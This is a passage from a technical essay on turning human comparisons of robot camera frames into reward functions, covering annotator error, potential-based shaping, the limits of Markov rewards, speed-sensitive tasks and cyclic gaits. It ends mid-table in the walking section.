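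Even with good depth information, one object can hide another. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey, list occlusion, poor viewpoints, missing history and vague goals as reasons why it may be impossible to tell how far a task has progressed. They are discussing automatic models, but a person who looks at the same images has the same difficulty. (For some tasks no camera angle would help, because the deciding fact isn't visible in any single frame.)

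A vague goal can make good annotators disagree. "Stack the green block on the red one" doesn't specify whether the stack counts if half of the green block hangs over the edge. One annotator may treat that frame as finished and another as a near miss that the arm should correct. A clearer instruction would help here, but a better camera wouldn't, because both annotators can already see where the block is.

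Some pairs are also just too close. Both Torne and colleagues and Abramson and colleagues train their networks with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning choices between pairs into scores. It gives each state a score f, and the probability that a person prefers y to x is

1 / (1 + e^−(f(y) − f(x)))

If the scores are equal, the probability that a person chooses y is 50%. It rises to about 73% when y scores one point higher and about 95% when y scores three points higher. So under this model, people make mistakes mostly on near-ties. This seems to describe someone comparing two block positions a few millimetres apart reasonably well. It poorly describes the grasping illusion, in which people confidently chose the wrong clip.

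Most of these methods have a way to leave close pairs unranked. Torne and colleagues let people skip a pair, and Nie and colleagues allow the scores to vary a little during a stall. Cabi and colleagues ignore pairs whose sketched heights differ by 0.2 or less. For a curve that rises steadily from 0 to 1, this threshold removes about 36% of all pairs.

Skipping close calls makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but the close calls may matter most for precise work. A USB plug one millimetre from the socket looks much like a plug two millimetres away, and the robot needs guidance most over those last few millimetres. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about automatic progress models, which can miss precise alignment, slight movements and an unstable grasp. They suggest adding force and touch readings to the images.

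People can also misjudge a task they don't understand well. Suppose the blue block is sitting on the red one while the arm is holding the green one. The arm has to put the green block down and move the blue one out of the way before it can stack anything. Putting the green block down looks like a step backwards to someone who expects the arm to pick it up and carry it across. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may focus on what is easy to judge locally, and that a character trained on those marks may avoid an action that raters have often marked as an error, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

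### When to trust a comparison

A comparison is reliable only if the camera view shows the difference between the two frames. To tell whether the arm is holding the green block or hovering in front of it, the annotator needs to see the fingers touching the block, or a gap opening between the block and the floor. A second camera at right angles to the first would show when the gripper only appears to be holding the block. If the gripper hides the block from every camera, the right answer is "I don't know", and the interface should allow it.

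The annotator needs to know exactly what counts as finished and to have seen the task done, preferably including attempts in which the robot has to undo something. The volunteers in the kitchen experiment managed with one video and a few examples, but their mistakes could only slow the robot down. When the answers define the reward, it makes sense to require more practice and to have a second person judge some of the same pairs. After each round of training, someone also needs to check new recordings from camera angles that the reward model doesn't use, because the policy may have learned to exploit the angles it does use.

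Direct measurements of human accuracy are hard to find. The figures above measure agreement between a person and a machine, compliance with a protocol, or the success of a robot trained on the answers. A direct test would be fairly easy in simulation, where researchers can read the exact position of every block. They could take two states, run a competent policy many times from each, and record how often and how quickly it finishes. They could then show people a frame of each state and count how often people choose the one with the better record.

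The same experiment could measure agreement by showing each pair to several people, and consistency by showing it to them again a week later. Researchers could vary the camera angle, the annotators' experience and the size of the difference between frames to find out how quickly accuracy falls as the frames become harder to tell apart. They would also need to repeat the test on recordings from a robot trained on those same people's answers, because the grasping illusion appeared in that setting.

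## What an ordering of states can express as a reward

Suppose annotators passed such a test perfectly. For any two states of the basket, they pick the one closer to success, and their answers never conflict. The robot still can't train on these answers directly, because it maximises a sum of numerical rewards and the answers give only an order. What it learns depends on how engineers turn that order into scores and the scores into rewards.

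### From an order to a score

To find numbers that agree with the comparisons, we need the order to be complete, meaning that for any two states the annotators either rank one above the other or call them level. The order also has to be transitive, so that no chain of answers ranks a state above itself. If there are finitely many states, we can then score each one by counting the states ranked below it.

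Take five states from the stacking task: the gripper far from the green block, the gripper beside it, the gripper closed around it on the floor, green held above red, and green resting on red. Their scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 if we divide by 4. The count always respects the order. If y ranks above x, then everything below x is also below y, and so is x itself, so y scores at least one more. Level states have the same states below them and get the same score. (An order that contradicts itself, as in walking, has no score at all.)

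Counting was an arbitrary choice, though. Scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 1 agree with every comparison too, and so do the squares or square roots of the original scores. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves their order. More comparisons won't help to choose between these scores, because they all agree with every possible comparison.

Picking the best of several candidates requires only their order, as Liang and colleagues note. But a policy has to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes, and that choice also depends on how far apart the scores are.

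Suppose the arm is holding the green block by a corner, in a state that scores 0.5. It can keep holding, or it can try to place the block, with a 60% chance of a finished stack (score 1) and a 40% chance of losing the block for good (score 0). Trying has an average score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, so it is better than holding. If we take the square root of every score, 0 and 1 stay the same but 0.5 becomes 0.71. Trying still averages 0.60, so holding is now better. Both sets of scores rank the states in the same order, so annotators who only provide that order haven't specified how much risk the arm should take.

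The same thing happens even when nothing is random, because the robot adds up scores over time. Suppose one route passes through two states that both score 0.5, and another passes through states that score 0.1 and 0.8. The totals are 1.0 and 0.9, so the robot takes the first route. Squaring the scores keeps the states in the same order, but the totals become 0.50 and 0.65, so the robot takes the second.

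One remedy is to ask people about gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences among gambles satisfy four conditions, those preferences determine a score, apart from the choice of zero and unit. An annotator would have to say whether a shaky grip is better or worse than a 60% chance of a finished stack, then a 70% chance, and so on. These questions are much harder than asking which frame is closer to success. The other remedy is to reward the robot in a way that makes the distances unimportant.

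### Paying for the level

The simplest reward is the score itself, given at every timestep. Cabi and colleagues reward their robots this way. Whether this works depends heavily on what happens when the robot succeeds.

Suppose the episode ends as soon as the green block rests on the red one, and γ is 0.99. The arm is holding green above red, in a state that scores 0.8. If it completes the stack, it collects 1 and the payments stop. If it holds the block there indefinitely, it collects

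0.8 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.8 × 100 = 80

So a robot that learns well will learn not to finish the task. A bonus for finishing would have to exceed 79 to change that, and the required bonus grows as γ approaches 1.

*Fiatlux* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, avoids the same problem by giving each completion bonus only once. Once installed, the new bulb stays in its socket, so a bonus at every timestep would keep rewarding the robot for standing idle when it still has to throw away the old bulb.

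Episodes of fixed length remove the trap in a different way. Cabi and colleagues run every episode for 200 timesteps unless they have to stop it for safety, so finishing early doesn't cut off the payments. With 100 timesteps left, holding the green block at 0.8 is worth about 50.7, and a finished stack that scores 1 for the rest of the episode is worth about 63.4. The arm does better to finish. (It also does better to finish soon, and that time pressure matters for tasks in which speed is part of the goal.)

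Even with fixed-length episodes, the reward can discourage risky attempts. If an attempt to place the block has a 60% chance of success and otherwise loses the block for good, it is worth 0.6 × 63.4, or about 38, while holding is worth 50.7. The arm will try only if its chance of success is above 80%, a threshold that comes from the score of 0.8 for holding. When the reward model meets Cabi and colleagues' limits for finished and unfinished frames, the threshold for such an all-or-nothing attempt is at most about 78% (0.7 divided by 0.9). Most drops in the basket are recoverable, which lowers the threshold further and may explain why the arms did attempt the stack.

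### Paying for the change

Engineers can also reward only success, giving 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else. This reward uses only the top of the order, so the distances between the other scores can't distort the task. But Popov and colleagues' simulated arm learned nothing from it. Adding a reward for progress helps the robot find the goal but can also change what the robot ends up doing.

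*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives an example with a bicycle. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To guide the rider, somebody adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forwards now earns 2 and a move backwards loses 1, so the rider gains 1 each time it goes forwards and back, and can repeat this forever. This happened in a 1998 experiment, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal and didn't penalise it for driving away. It went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

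The repair is to charge for lost progress at the same rate. Give each state x a potential Φ(x), which can be the score from the comparisons, and pay the change in potential at each step. With discounting, the payment for moving from x₀ to x₁ is

γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)

Over T steps, the discounted payments add up to

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + [γ²Φ(x₂) − γΦ(x₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(x_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(x_T₋₁)]

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, and only the two ends survive:

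γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

For example, if the potential goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 with γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards are 0.295 and 0.289. Their sum is 0.584, which equals 0.99² × 0.8 − 0.2, so what the robot does in between doesn't affect it. If the robot drops the block and picks it up again, the loss and the gain cancel, so it can't increase its total reward by repeating the drop.

If the robot carries on indefinitely, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the sum becomes −Φ(x₀). The robot doesn't choose its starting state, so these added rewards change every policy's total by the same amount. This is the core of the proof in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) that adding such rewards to any reward function leaves the best policies unchanged. The paper also proves a converse, that unless we know more about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart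 from rescaling it, can make the wrong policy best.

This largely solves the problem of the arbitrary distances. The scores, their squares and their square roots are all valid potentials, so using any of them leaves the best policy unchanged. A poor choice can still slow the robot's learning.

Used this way, the potential no longer defines the task. If the change in potential were the only reward, every policy would earn −Φ(x₀), so stacking would earn the arm no more than doing nothing. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding the change in potential to the reward leads to the same updates as leaving it out and starting with estimates of future reward based on the potential. The annotators' order therefore gives the robot a head start, but engineers still need a separate test for success to define the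 task.

The guarantee can fail if the episode really ends after T steps, because γᵀΦ(x_T) then doesn't shrink to zero and the robot can influence it. Nie and colleagues therefore give every final state a potential of zero. *AtomicRL* (2026), a method for long manipulation tasks, instead gives no progress reward on the last transition. This leaves the robot with credit for the potential it had just before the end, so an arm that runs out of time with green held above red keeps part of its reward. *AtomicRL* gradually reduces the weight of progress rewards during training, which should limit the harm.

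A more common shortcut is to pay the plain increment, Φ(x₁) − Φ(x₀), and let the learning algorithm discount it as usual. The missing γ looks trivial. But Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, point out that the terms no longer cancel. What remains over an unlimited episode is

−Φ(x₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(x₁) + γΦ(x₂) + γ²Φ(x₃) + …]

The bracketed term equals the reward the robot would receive if engineers rewarded it for the level at each step. Under discounting, rewarding plain increments therefore leads to the same policy as rewarding the level at every step forever, and it makes the robot cautious about risky moves again.

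The table shows this calculation for an arm holding green above red at 0.8, with γ = 0.99. Success ends the episode. If the arm gambles, it has a 60% chance of success and otherwise loses the block permanently. Final states have a potential of zero wherever the reward is the discounted change.

| Payment | Finish for certain | Hold forever | Gamble at 60% | What the arm does if it can only gamble or hold |
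|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at each step | 1 | 80 | 0.6 | Holds |
| Plain increment | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Holds |
| Discounted change in potential | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Either |
| Success only | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Gambles |
| Success plus discounted change | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 | Gambles |

The last two rows differ by 0.8 in every column, as the theorem requires.

Tan and colleagues report an effect of this kind on real robots. Across three tasks, the average success rate was 85.0% with success plus the discounted change, and 41.3% without this form of reward. They describe robots that reached a good-enough state and stayed there. The size of the drop surely depends on the tasks, since waiting is attractive only when the last step is risky. Their success test also comes from the same learned model, and it counts a task as finished once estimated progress reaches 0.95. The theorem protects the robot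 from a badly spaced potential, but not from a test that counts an unfinished stack as a success.

Cao and colleagues use plain increments, which they discount and add up over short chunks of actions. The caution applies to these increments in principle, though the problem may be barely noticeable in a task where the robot can undo most mistakes.

*Fiatlux* uses another rule for climbing the ladder. The robot gets a reward each time it exceeds its greatest height so far. Climbing the same stretch twice brings no extra reward, but the robot keeps what it has if it later comes down, so the benchmark adds a separate penalty for falling. The same rule would be a mistake for throwing away the old bulb, because the robot could carry the bulb almost to the crate, drop it there and keep nearly all the reward. This argument rests only on arithmetic, since none of the baselines that *Fiatlux* reports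 learned from these rewards.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Unlike the other rewards, the record-height reward depends on how high the robot has already been, as well as on where it is now and what it does next. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is called a Markov reward, and most reinforcement learning assumes one. A score for each state is a special case of a Markov reward, so if no Markov reward can express a task, no ordering of states can express it either.

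Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments. They showed this for each of three ways to define a task: a list of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

One of their counterexamples has only two states and two actions, and the robot must use each action in exactly one of the states. We can put this in terms of blocks. An arm picks up a green block and then a red one, and drops each into the left or the right tray. The blocks must end up in different trays, but it doesn't matter which goes where. Suppose the state records only which block is in the gripper. A Markov reward then consists of four numbers, one for each block and tray:

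| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Green left, red right | G_left + R_right | Yes |
| Green right, red left | G_right + R_left | Yes |
| Both left | G_left + R_left | No |
| Both right | G_right + R_right | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to the sum of all four numbers, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The averages are therefore equal, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies both red numbers by the same factor.

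In another of their examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. If a reward makes always going left and always going up both best, then left and up are equally good moves at every square, and a robot that mixes them does just as well.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random ones in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random lists of policies aren't much like the jobs people give robots, so we can't infer from this how often a real task would have no Markov reward. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that checks whether a suitable reward exists and constructs one if it does. But the algorithm needs a complete description of the environment, which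 nobody has for a real arm and a basket of blocks.

It would be easy to read too much into these results. A Markov reward can make any single policy best, provided the policy chooses one definite action in each state. Just pay 1 for the action that the policy would take and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, acknowledge this but think it sets the bar too low. Training on a complex task almost never finds the best policy, so the reward should also rank the imperfect policies correctly. (Whoever wrote the reward in this way would also need to know the right policy already.)

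By that stricter standard, they identify three kinds of task that Markov rewards mostly can't express.

Some tasks have several goals, and a Markov reward can combine them only by a weighted sum. Suppose the arm supplies parts to two machines, and what matters is how well it supplies the worse-off one. Policy A supplies the machines at levels 1 and 0, policy B at 0 and 1, and policy C at 0.4 each. C is the best of these, but no positive weights give it the highest score. With equal weights of 0.5, for instance, A and B each score 0.5 and C scores 0.4. A weighted sum also can't express a rule that puts safety strictly first and speed second.

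In other tasks, we may want to avoid risk in the total reward. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would prefer the reliable policy. They prove that no new Markov reward can express this caution by making its total, for example, the square root of the old total on every conceivable trajectory when γ is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories alike, their totals can differ only in zero point and unit.

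Unlike the ordering of states, which allowed squares and square roots of the reward, a ranking of whole trajectories fixes the distances between rewards because it forces trade-offs between one moment and another. This is one reason to ask people about longer pieces of behaviour. However, the theorem assumes a ranking of every imaginable trajectory, including ones the robot could never produce. Skalse and Abate point out that ranking only the possible trajectories may not fix the distances.

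The third kind concerns what the robot could do. "Always be able to return to the starting position" requires the arm to avoid getting stuck, but not to actually return. In one known environment, someone could list every state from which the arm can return and write a reward from that list, but no single reward expresses the task in all environments.

A Markov reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if they satisfy the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern and a fifth, roughly that delaying an outcome by one step shrinks its importance by the factor γ. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) summarises this result.

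### Putting the history into the state

Many of these examples can be solved by adding information to the state. If the state in the tray task also records where the green block went, we can give a reward of 1 when the red block goes into the other tray and 0 otherwise. The state for the robot on the grid needs to include its last direction, and the state for the climbing robot needs to include the greatest height it has reached. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues' limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the environment's own states, so a larger set of states can avoid them.

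Including the relevant history in the state is standard practice in small problems. Klassen describes a grid on which a robot must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The robot's position doesn't reveal how many flags it has, so the state includes the count. There are five possible counts, so this takes five times as many states as position alone. If the robot could collect the flags in any order and the state had to record whether it had each one, there would be 16 times as many. Twenty such yes-or-no facts would multiply the number of states by about a million, and remembering the entire history would require far more. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to doubt that a robot could learn rewards that depend on the whole history.

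Adding these facts to the state creates further problems when the order comes from human comparisons. Annotators need to see that the gripper hit the red block ten seconds ago and take it into account, and both the reward model and the policy need that fact as an input. The order also has to cover the new states, so people must judge whether green held above red after a collision is closer to success than an open gripper beside green with no collision, and this question may not have an answer.

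Several reward signals together can express some of what a single one cannot. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of deterministic policies, including the two that separate the blocks, some combination of signals picks out that set. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies signals in strict order of priority, such as safety before speed, and shows that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward. Someone still has to choose the signals, and a single progress curve supplies only one.

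### The tasks that fit

The arguments above allow a fairly exact description of the tasks that an ordering of states can specify. The robot has to reach and hold a recognisable condition, and nearness to that condition has to be well ordered along the way. More fully:

- Success is a property of the current state, and both the annotators and the reward model can recognise it.
- The aim is to reach success and keep it until the episode ends. Two attempts that do this in the same time are equally good, however they got there.
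- Nearness to success puts the states that the robot is likely to visit in a complete and transitive order, with the successful states at the top.
- The order reflects what the robot can do from each state. Except when it is unlucky, a good next move never takes it to a lower-ranked state.

The last condition means that annotators can't rank states by how close to finished they look. When the blue block is in the way on top of the red one, a state with the green block back on the floor and the gripper free must rank above one with the green block in the gripper. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the total reward the best policy would still collect from each state. If the annotators' order agrees with that ideal and the robot's actions have predictable results, the arm needs only the order, because it can always move to the highest-ranked state within reach. When results are uncertain,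 the arm also needs a reward for success, and the order can guide its learning without changing the goal.

Stacking ordinary blocks meets all four conditions, but stacking the fragile block fails the second, because a gentle landing and a hard one can end in the same stack.

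## Tasks in which speed matters

The fragile block has to come down slowly, but that is only one of the ways in which speed can be part of a task. Cabi and colleagues mention tasks "where variable speed is important" without dividing them any further. A robot may have to

- finish as soon as possible, as when an arm clears parcels from a conveyor belt;
- hold a target speed, as when it passes a scanner over a label at 10 cm a second;
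- change speed by phase, as when it carries the fragile block quickly but slows down just before contact;
- have the right momentum at one instant, as when it throws a ball, flips a pancake or drives in a nail.

Timestep comparisons usually lead a robot to finish soon, even if nobody asks for it. They can convey other requirements about speed only where the speed has an effect visible in a frame.

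### Why a frame hides speed

Suppose the arm has to carry a full cup of water slowly from a counter to a tray 60 cm away. The argument that a ranking of frames can't ask for this goes as follows:

1. The arm can take the cup through the same poses quickly or slowly.
2. A frame shows the pose but not the velocity.
3. A reward model that scores single frames therefore gives a fast carry and a slow carry the same score at the same pose.
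4. The robot's total reward is a sum over timesteps, so the two totals can differ only because the arm spends more or less time at each pose.

The premise most open to challenge is that frames don't show velocity, since a fast-moving cup may look blurred and the water in it tilts when the cup accelerates. If the arm takes a tenth of a second to reach its carrying speed, the surface tilts by about 17 degrees at 30 cm/s and about 6 degrees at 10 cm/s. But the arm accelerates for only one timestep, and once the water settles, frames from the fast and slow carries look alike.

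The faster of two attempts is at least as far along at every timestep, so if frames nearer the tray rank higher, it never scores lower than the slower one. In episodes of fixed length, rewarding the score itself at each timestep therefore favours speed, regardless of the spacing between scores or the discount factor. Rewarding the discounted change in score removes this preference, but discounting the success reward restores it.

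Changing the ranking doesn't help either. If annotators ranked a pose halfway through the movement higher than the one with the cup on the tray, the arm would stop halfway. If one extra timestep at a pose is worth having, so is the next, at least until the episode is nearly over. A reward that depends only on the pose can make the arm move as fast as possible, make it stop, or leave its speed open, but it can't specify a particular speed.

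### The full cup in numbers

In this example, an arm carries water 60 cm to a tray in an episode of 200 timesteps, at ten per second. Each frame's score, used as the reward, is the share of the distance covered so far. The arm reaches the tray in 20 timesteps at 30 cm/s and in 60 at 10 cm/s. Without discounting, the fast carry gets 10.5 on the way and 180 afterwards, for a total of 190.5. The slow carry gets 30.5 and 140, for a total of 170.5. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 77.6 and 62.1. The robot gets more reward by rushing in both cases, and so far nothing in the reward reflects the water.

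A spill changes this because people can see it. If annotators rank a tray with a puddle below a dry one, the fast carry loses reward whenever it spills. Suppose the slow carry never spills and the fast one can spill only as the cup stops. The table gives the chance of a spill at which the two carries are equally good. Below that chance, the robot prefers the fast carry.

| Score for the cup on the tray with a puddle | Break-even chance without discounting | Break-even chance with γ = 0.99 |
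|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 37% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 46% |
| 0 | 11% | 23% |

Even if a spill is as bad as never having left the counter, the discounted reward still favours rushing when nearly a quarter of fast carries end in a spill. Nobody chose that figure. It follows from the discount factor, the episode length and the spill's score, and the annotators' ranking determines none of these. A real arm could also move at speeds in between, and it would settle on the one that best balanced time against spills under this arbitrary weighting.

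The puddle also reflects only one reason to go slowly. If the tea is hot and a child is standing next to the arm, carrying it fast is wrong even if none happens to spill and the last frame looks perfect.

### Target speeds, gentle contact and throws

The scanner is probably the hardest case. Passing it over the label at 10 cm/s or at 40 cm/s leaves the same parcel in the same place, so an annotator has no reason to rank either pass lower. Laying a bead of glue also requires a steady speed, but it is an easier case. If the glue flows at a constant rate, a nozzle that moves too fast leaves a thin bead and one that moves too slowly leaves a thick one, so annotators can rank frames by the bead's thickness.

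Slowing down before contact is similar to the cup example. A crack in the fragile block, or a red block knocked out of position, would show in later frames, and annotators could rank those frames lower. But if the block survives most hard landings, annotators will have few damaged frames to rank lower, and the robot will break some blocks to save time.

In their USB experiment, where contact was delicate, Cabi and colleagues passed the policy's velocity commands through a separate safety controller, which used a previously learned model to limit excess force. This seems to me like sensible engineering, but it means the experiment doesn't show that sketches can teach a gentle touch.

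Throwing is different because the result is visible even though the release speed that determines it isn't. Suppose the arm releases a ball horizontally, 45 cm above the rim of a bin whose centre is a metre away. The ball takes about 0.3 seconds to fall to the rim, so it must leave the gripper at about 3.3 m/s to reach the centre. At 2.5 m/s it lands 24 cm short. The frames at release can look identical for both speeds, and at ten frames a second the whole flight lasts about three frames.

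People can still rank a ball in the bin above a ball on the floor, so their comparisons state the goal but give the robot little help in reaching it. Ranking the earlier frames by how near the ball is to the bin would mislead the robot, because it favours holding the ball out towards the bin over drawing it back for a throw. Comparisons work better for hammering a nail, since each blow leaves the nail a little deeper and every later frame shows how deep. Neither Cabi and colleagues' tasks nor the newer robot experiments below include throwing, flipping or hammering, so this part of the argument rests on the physics of these tasks.

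### Adding velocity to the state

One could object that the argument depends on leaving velocity out of the reward model's input. If the input includes velocity, two cups in the same pose moving at 10 cm/s and 30 cm/s are in different states, and people can rank the slower one higher.

This is right in principle, but the annotators now have to see the speed. When they sketch, they drag a cursor through the video, so the motion on their screen depends on their own hand as much as on the robot. To judge speed, they need to watch a clip at its true pace or read a measurement, so they are no longer comparing two frames.

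The ranking also has to weigh speed against position, and asking which moment is "closer to success" gets this wrong. Suppose the reward subtracts a fixed penalty at every timestep in which the cup moves at 30 cm/s. Without discounting, the fast carry is ahead by 20 before the penalty and lasts 20 timesteps, so the penalty has to exceed 1 to reverse that lead. A fast-moving cup nine tenths of the way to the tray must then score below a cup that hasn't left the counter. With γ = 0.99, the penalty has to exceed about 0.86, and the fast cup must still score below the starting point for most of the trip. An annotator asked which moment is closer to success would surely choose the cup near the tray.

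Engineers could avoid the question by measuring the speed themselves. Cabi and colleagues' arm takes velocity commands as its actions, so a reward that also depended on the action could penalize fast ones directly. The reward would then combine progress learned from people's comparisons with a written speed limit. For a full cup, I think this is better than hoping that annotators will convey "10 cm a second" through their rankings. But it brings back some of the hand-written reward design that comparisons were supposed to replace, and someone has to know the right speed.

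### How well people judge speed from video

Even when people can watch the motion, they may misjudge it. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), volunteers judged simulated robots from videos of complete policies. In each round a language model wrote six reward functions, the computer trained a robot on each, and a volunteer picked the best and worst of the six videos. The language model used those choices to write the next six.

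Two of the tasks were to make a humanoid and a four-legged "ant" run as fast as possible. Volunteers compared how long the robots took to cover the same distance and also looked at their posture. In the first round of one humanoid trial that the paper describes in detail, the volunteer correctly eliminated two robots that mostly spun on the spot and recognised two others as slower. The remaining two had true task scores of 4.520 and 5.937, which the volunteer couldn't see. The volunteer judged their speed by how quickly each left the picture, and chose the lower-scoring one because they were running in slightly different directions.

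A robot running across the picture leaves the frame sooner than an equally fast one running partly towards the camera. The same volunteer chose a policy scoring 6.363 over one scoring 6.813 in the fourth round, but ended with one scoring 6.983. Yu and colleagues say that in most cases choices closely matched those based on the true scores. So people noticed large differences but sometimes missed smaller ones, which is a much milder problem than not seeing speed at all.

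The final scores were as follows:

| Who chose the videos | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no feedback) | 8.306 | 9.350 |
| Volunteers | 8.392 | 11.142 |
| A program that used the true scores | 9.227 | 12.040 |

Volunteers' feedback seems to have clearly helped the ant but barely helped the humanoid. I wouldn't make much of the difference, because only five volunteers worked on these two tasks and three others, and the scores varied a lot between runs. The comparison with the program is also a little unfair to the volunteers, because the program's result was the best true score from any round, while theirs could come only from policies they had picked.

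In some tasks, volunteers could judge speed by something else they could see. When a robot hand had to spin an object to a target orientation, a new target appeared after each success, so volunteers could watch how often the target changed. By contrast, Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, because people couldn't tell from the video whether it had obeyed. An instruction to hold a particular speed, such as 10 cm a second, could pose the same difficulty, because people would have to measure the speed rather than just judge which moment was faster.

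### Hesitation and time-to-completion rewards

Many recent reward models learn from time labels instead of human comparisons. They are trained on videos of someone completing a task, in which each frame is labeled with the time left until the end. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for such models, lists several that estimate the time between two observations or the time to completion.

With these labels, every delay counts as distance from the goal. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, point out that this is a problem when the person in the video hesitates or stops to do something else. If each remaining frame lowers the value by 1 and the person carries the cup in 60 frames, the first frame gets a value of −60. If the person pauses for 30 frames halfway, the first frame gets −90, and the value of every other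 frame before the pause also drops by 30. During the pause, nearly identical images get labels from about −60 to −30. A network trained on them will learn a value in between, which makes the halfway pose look further from the tray than it is.

Elapsed time also can't be used to distinguish hesitation from care. Someone who slows down because the cup is full produces the same kind of label as someone who slows down to look at their phone. In both cases the extra seconds are penalized, and a robot trained to reduce that penalty will try to eliminate them.

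Verghese and Atkeson avoid the bias by rewarding each movement separately. Their model learns from videos of people to predict where points on the relevant objects will move next. For each point, the robot's reward is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and the actual movement, or zero if the cosine is negative. A hesitation in the video affects the prediction only at that moment, not in earlier frames.

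But a cosine depends only on direction, so if the model predicts that the cup will move 4 pixels to the right, the robot gets the same reward for moving it 4 pixels or 12. The formula by itself even gives a slow carry more total reward, because the arm collects reward over 60 timesteps of movement instead of 20. Moving slowly happens to suit the full cup, but the robot would get still more reward by taking a minute.

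In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose reward model on more than 7,000 hours of robot and human recordings to predict how many seconds remain before a task is complete. Once the end of each task has been marked, the labels come from timestamps, so nobody has to compare frames or draw curves. The robot then receives −1 at every step until it succeeds, plus a term based on the change in predicted time. That term is a discounted change in potential, so only the −1 per step determines which behavior is optimal. Ignoring discounting, a careful carry of 60 steps incurs three times the penalty of a hasty one of 20.

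On four real tasks, such as putting bread in a basket and moving a steak with a spatula, robots trained this way from existing recordings succeeded in 82.5% of attempts on average, compared with 22.5% for robots that received only the −1. Finishing soon is a reasonable goal for these tasks. The successful runs were shorter in five of eight tests, and longer in three, than those of robots trained with Robometer, a reward model that also learned from comparisons of whole attempts. Both sets of robots received the −1 at every step, so this compares the guidance and doesn't test whether the −1 makes robots hurry. The average lengths also leave out failures, so a policy that finishes difficult attempts can look slower than one that fails them.

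The way Huang and colleagues train the model probably makes it less sensitive to speed. They show it eight frames taken at irregular intervals, often out of order, so that it has to judge the content of each frame and can't rely on its place in the sequence. Without the shuffling, the model's agreement with the true ranking of attempts falls from 0.704 to 0.159, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But irregular, shuffled frames also hide how fast the robot was moving, which the model would need to detect to recognise a careful carry.

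A common test of reward models would not expose this. It checks whether later frames of successful demonstrations get higher scores, and as Liang and colleagues point out, any score that rises with time can pass. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels assume the robot's aim is roughly to finish in the least time, and they suggest adding penalties related to energy, safety or precision in future work.

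## Walking and other cyclic tasks

Cabi and colleagues gave walking as their other example of a task that would be hard to sketch. A frame shows a walking robot's pose well enough, but the robot keeps returning to earlier poses.

### Why no score fits a stride

Divide a two-legged robot's stride into four phases. In phase A the left foot has just landed in front. In B the right leg swings past it, in C the right foot has landed in front, and in D the left leg swings past. Then the left foot lands and the robot is back in A. If people see frames from two neighbouring phases and have to say which is further along, they will choose B over A, C over B, D over C, and A over D. A score f that agreed with all four answers would need

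f(A) < f(B) < f(C) < f(D) < f(A)

which makes f(A) smaller than itself.

More reliable annotators wouldn't help. Suppose every annotator gives these four answers, and gives them again a week later. Each phase still wins one comparison and loses one, so the Bradley–Terry model fits best when all four phases have the same score. It then predicts that annotators choose between neighbouring phases at random, although they were unanimous.

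A sketched curve would hide the contradiction. Suppose an annotator draws a line that rises steadily through ten strides on a treadmill, from the first A to the last D. All the frames of A look alike, and so do all the frames of D. If we pair every A with every D, D comes later in 55 of the 100 pairs and earlier in 45. Cabi and colleagues' training ignores pairs whose heights are too close, which leaves 36 pairs with D later and 28 with D earlier. A reward model that scores single frames can't fit both groups, so it will give slightly higher scores to the phases that come late in the recorded stride. If the recording had run from C to B, it would have scored A and B slightly higher instead.

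Engineers could also ignore the contradiction and choose scores, say 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.8 for D. The table shows what a robot would earn in four timesteps if it starts and ends in D and each phase takes one timestep.

| Reward | One stride forwards | One stride backwards | Standing still in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at each timestep | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
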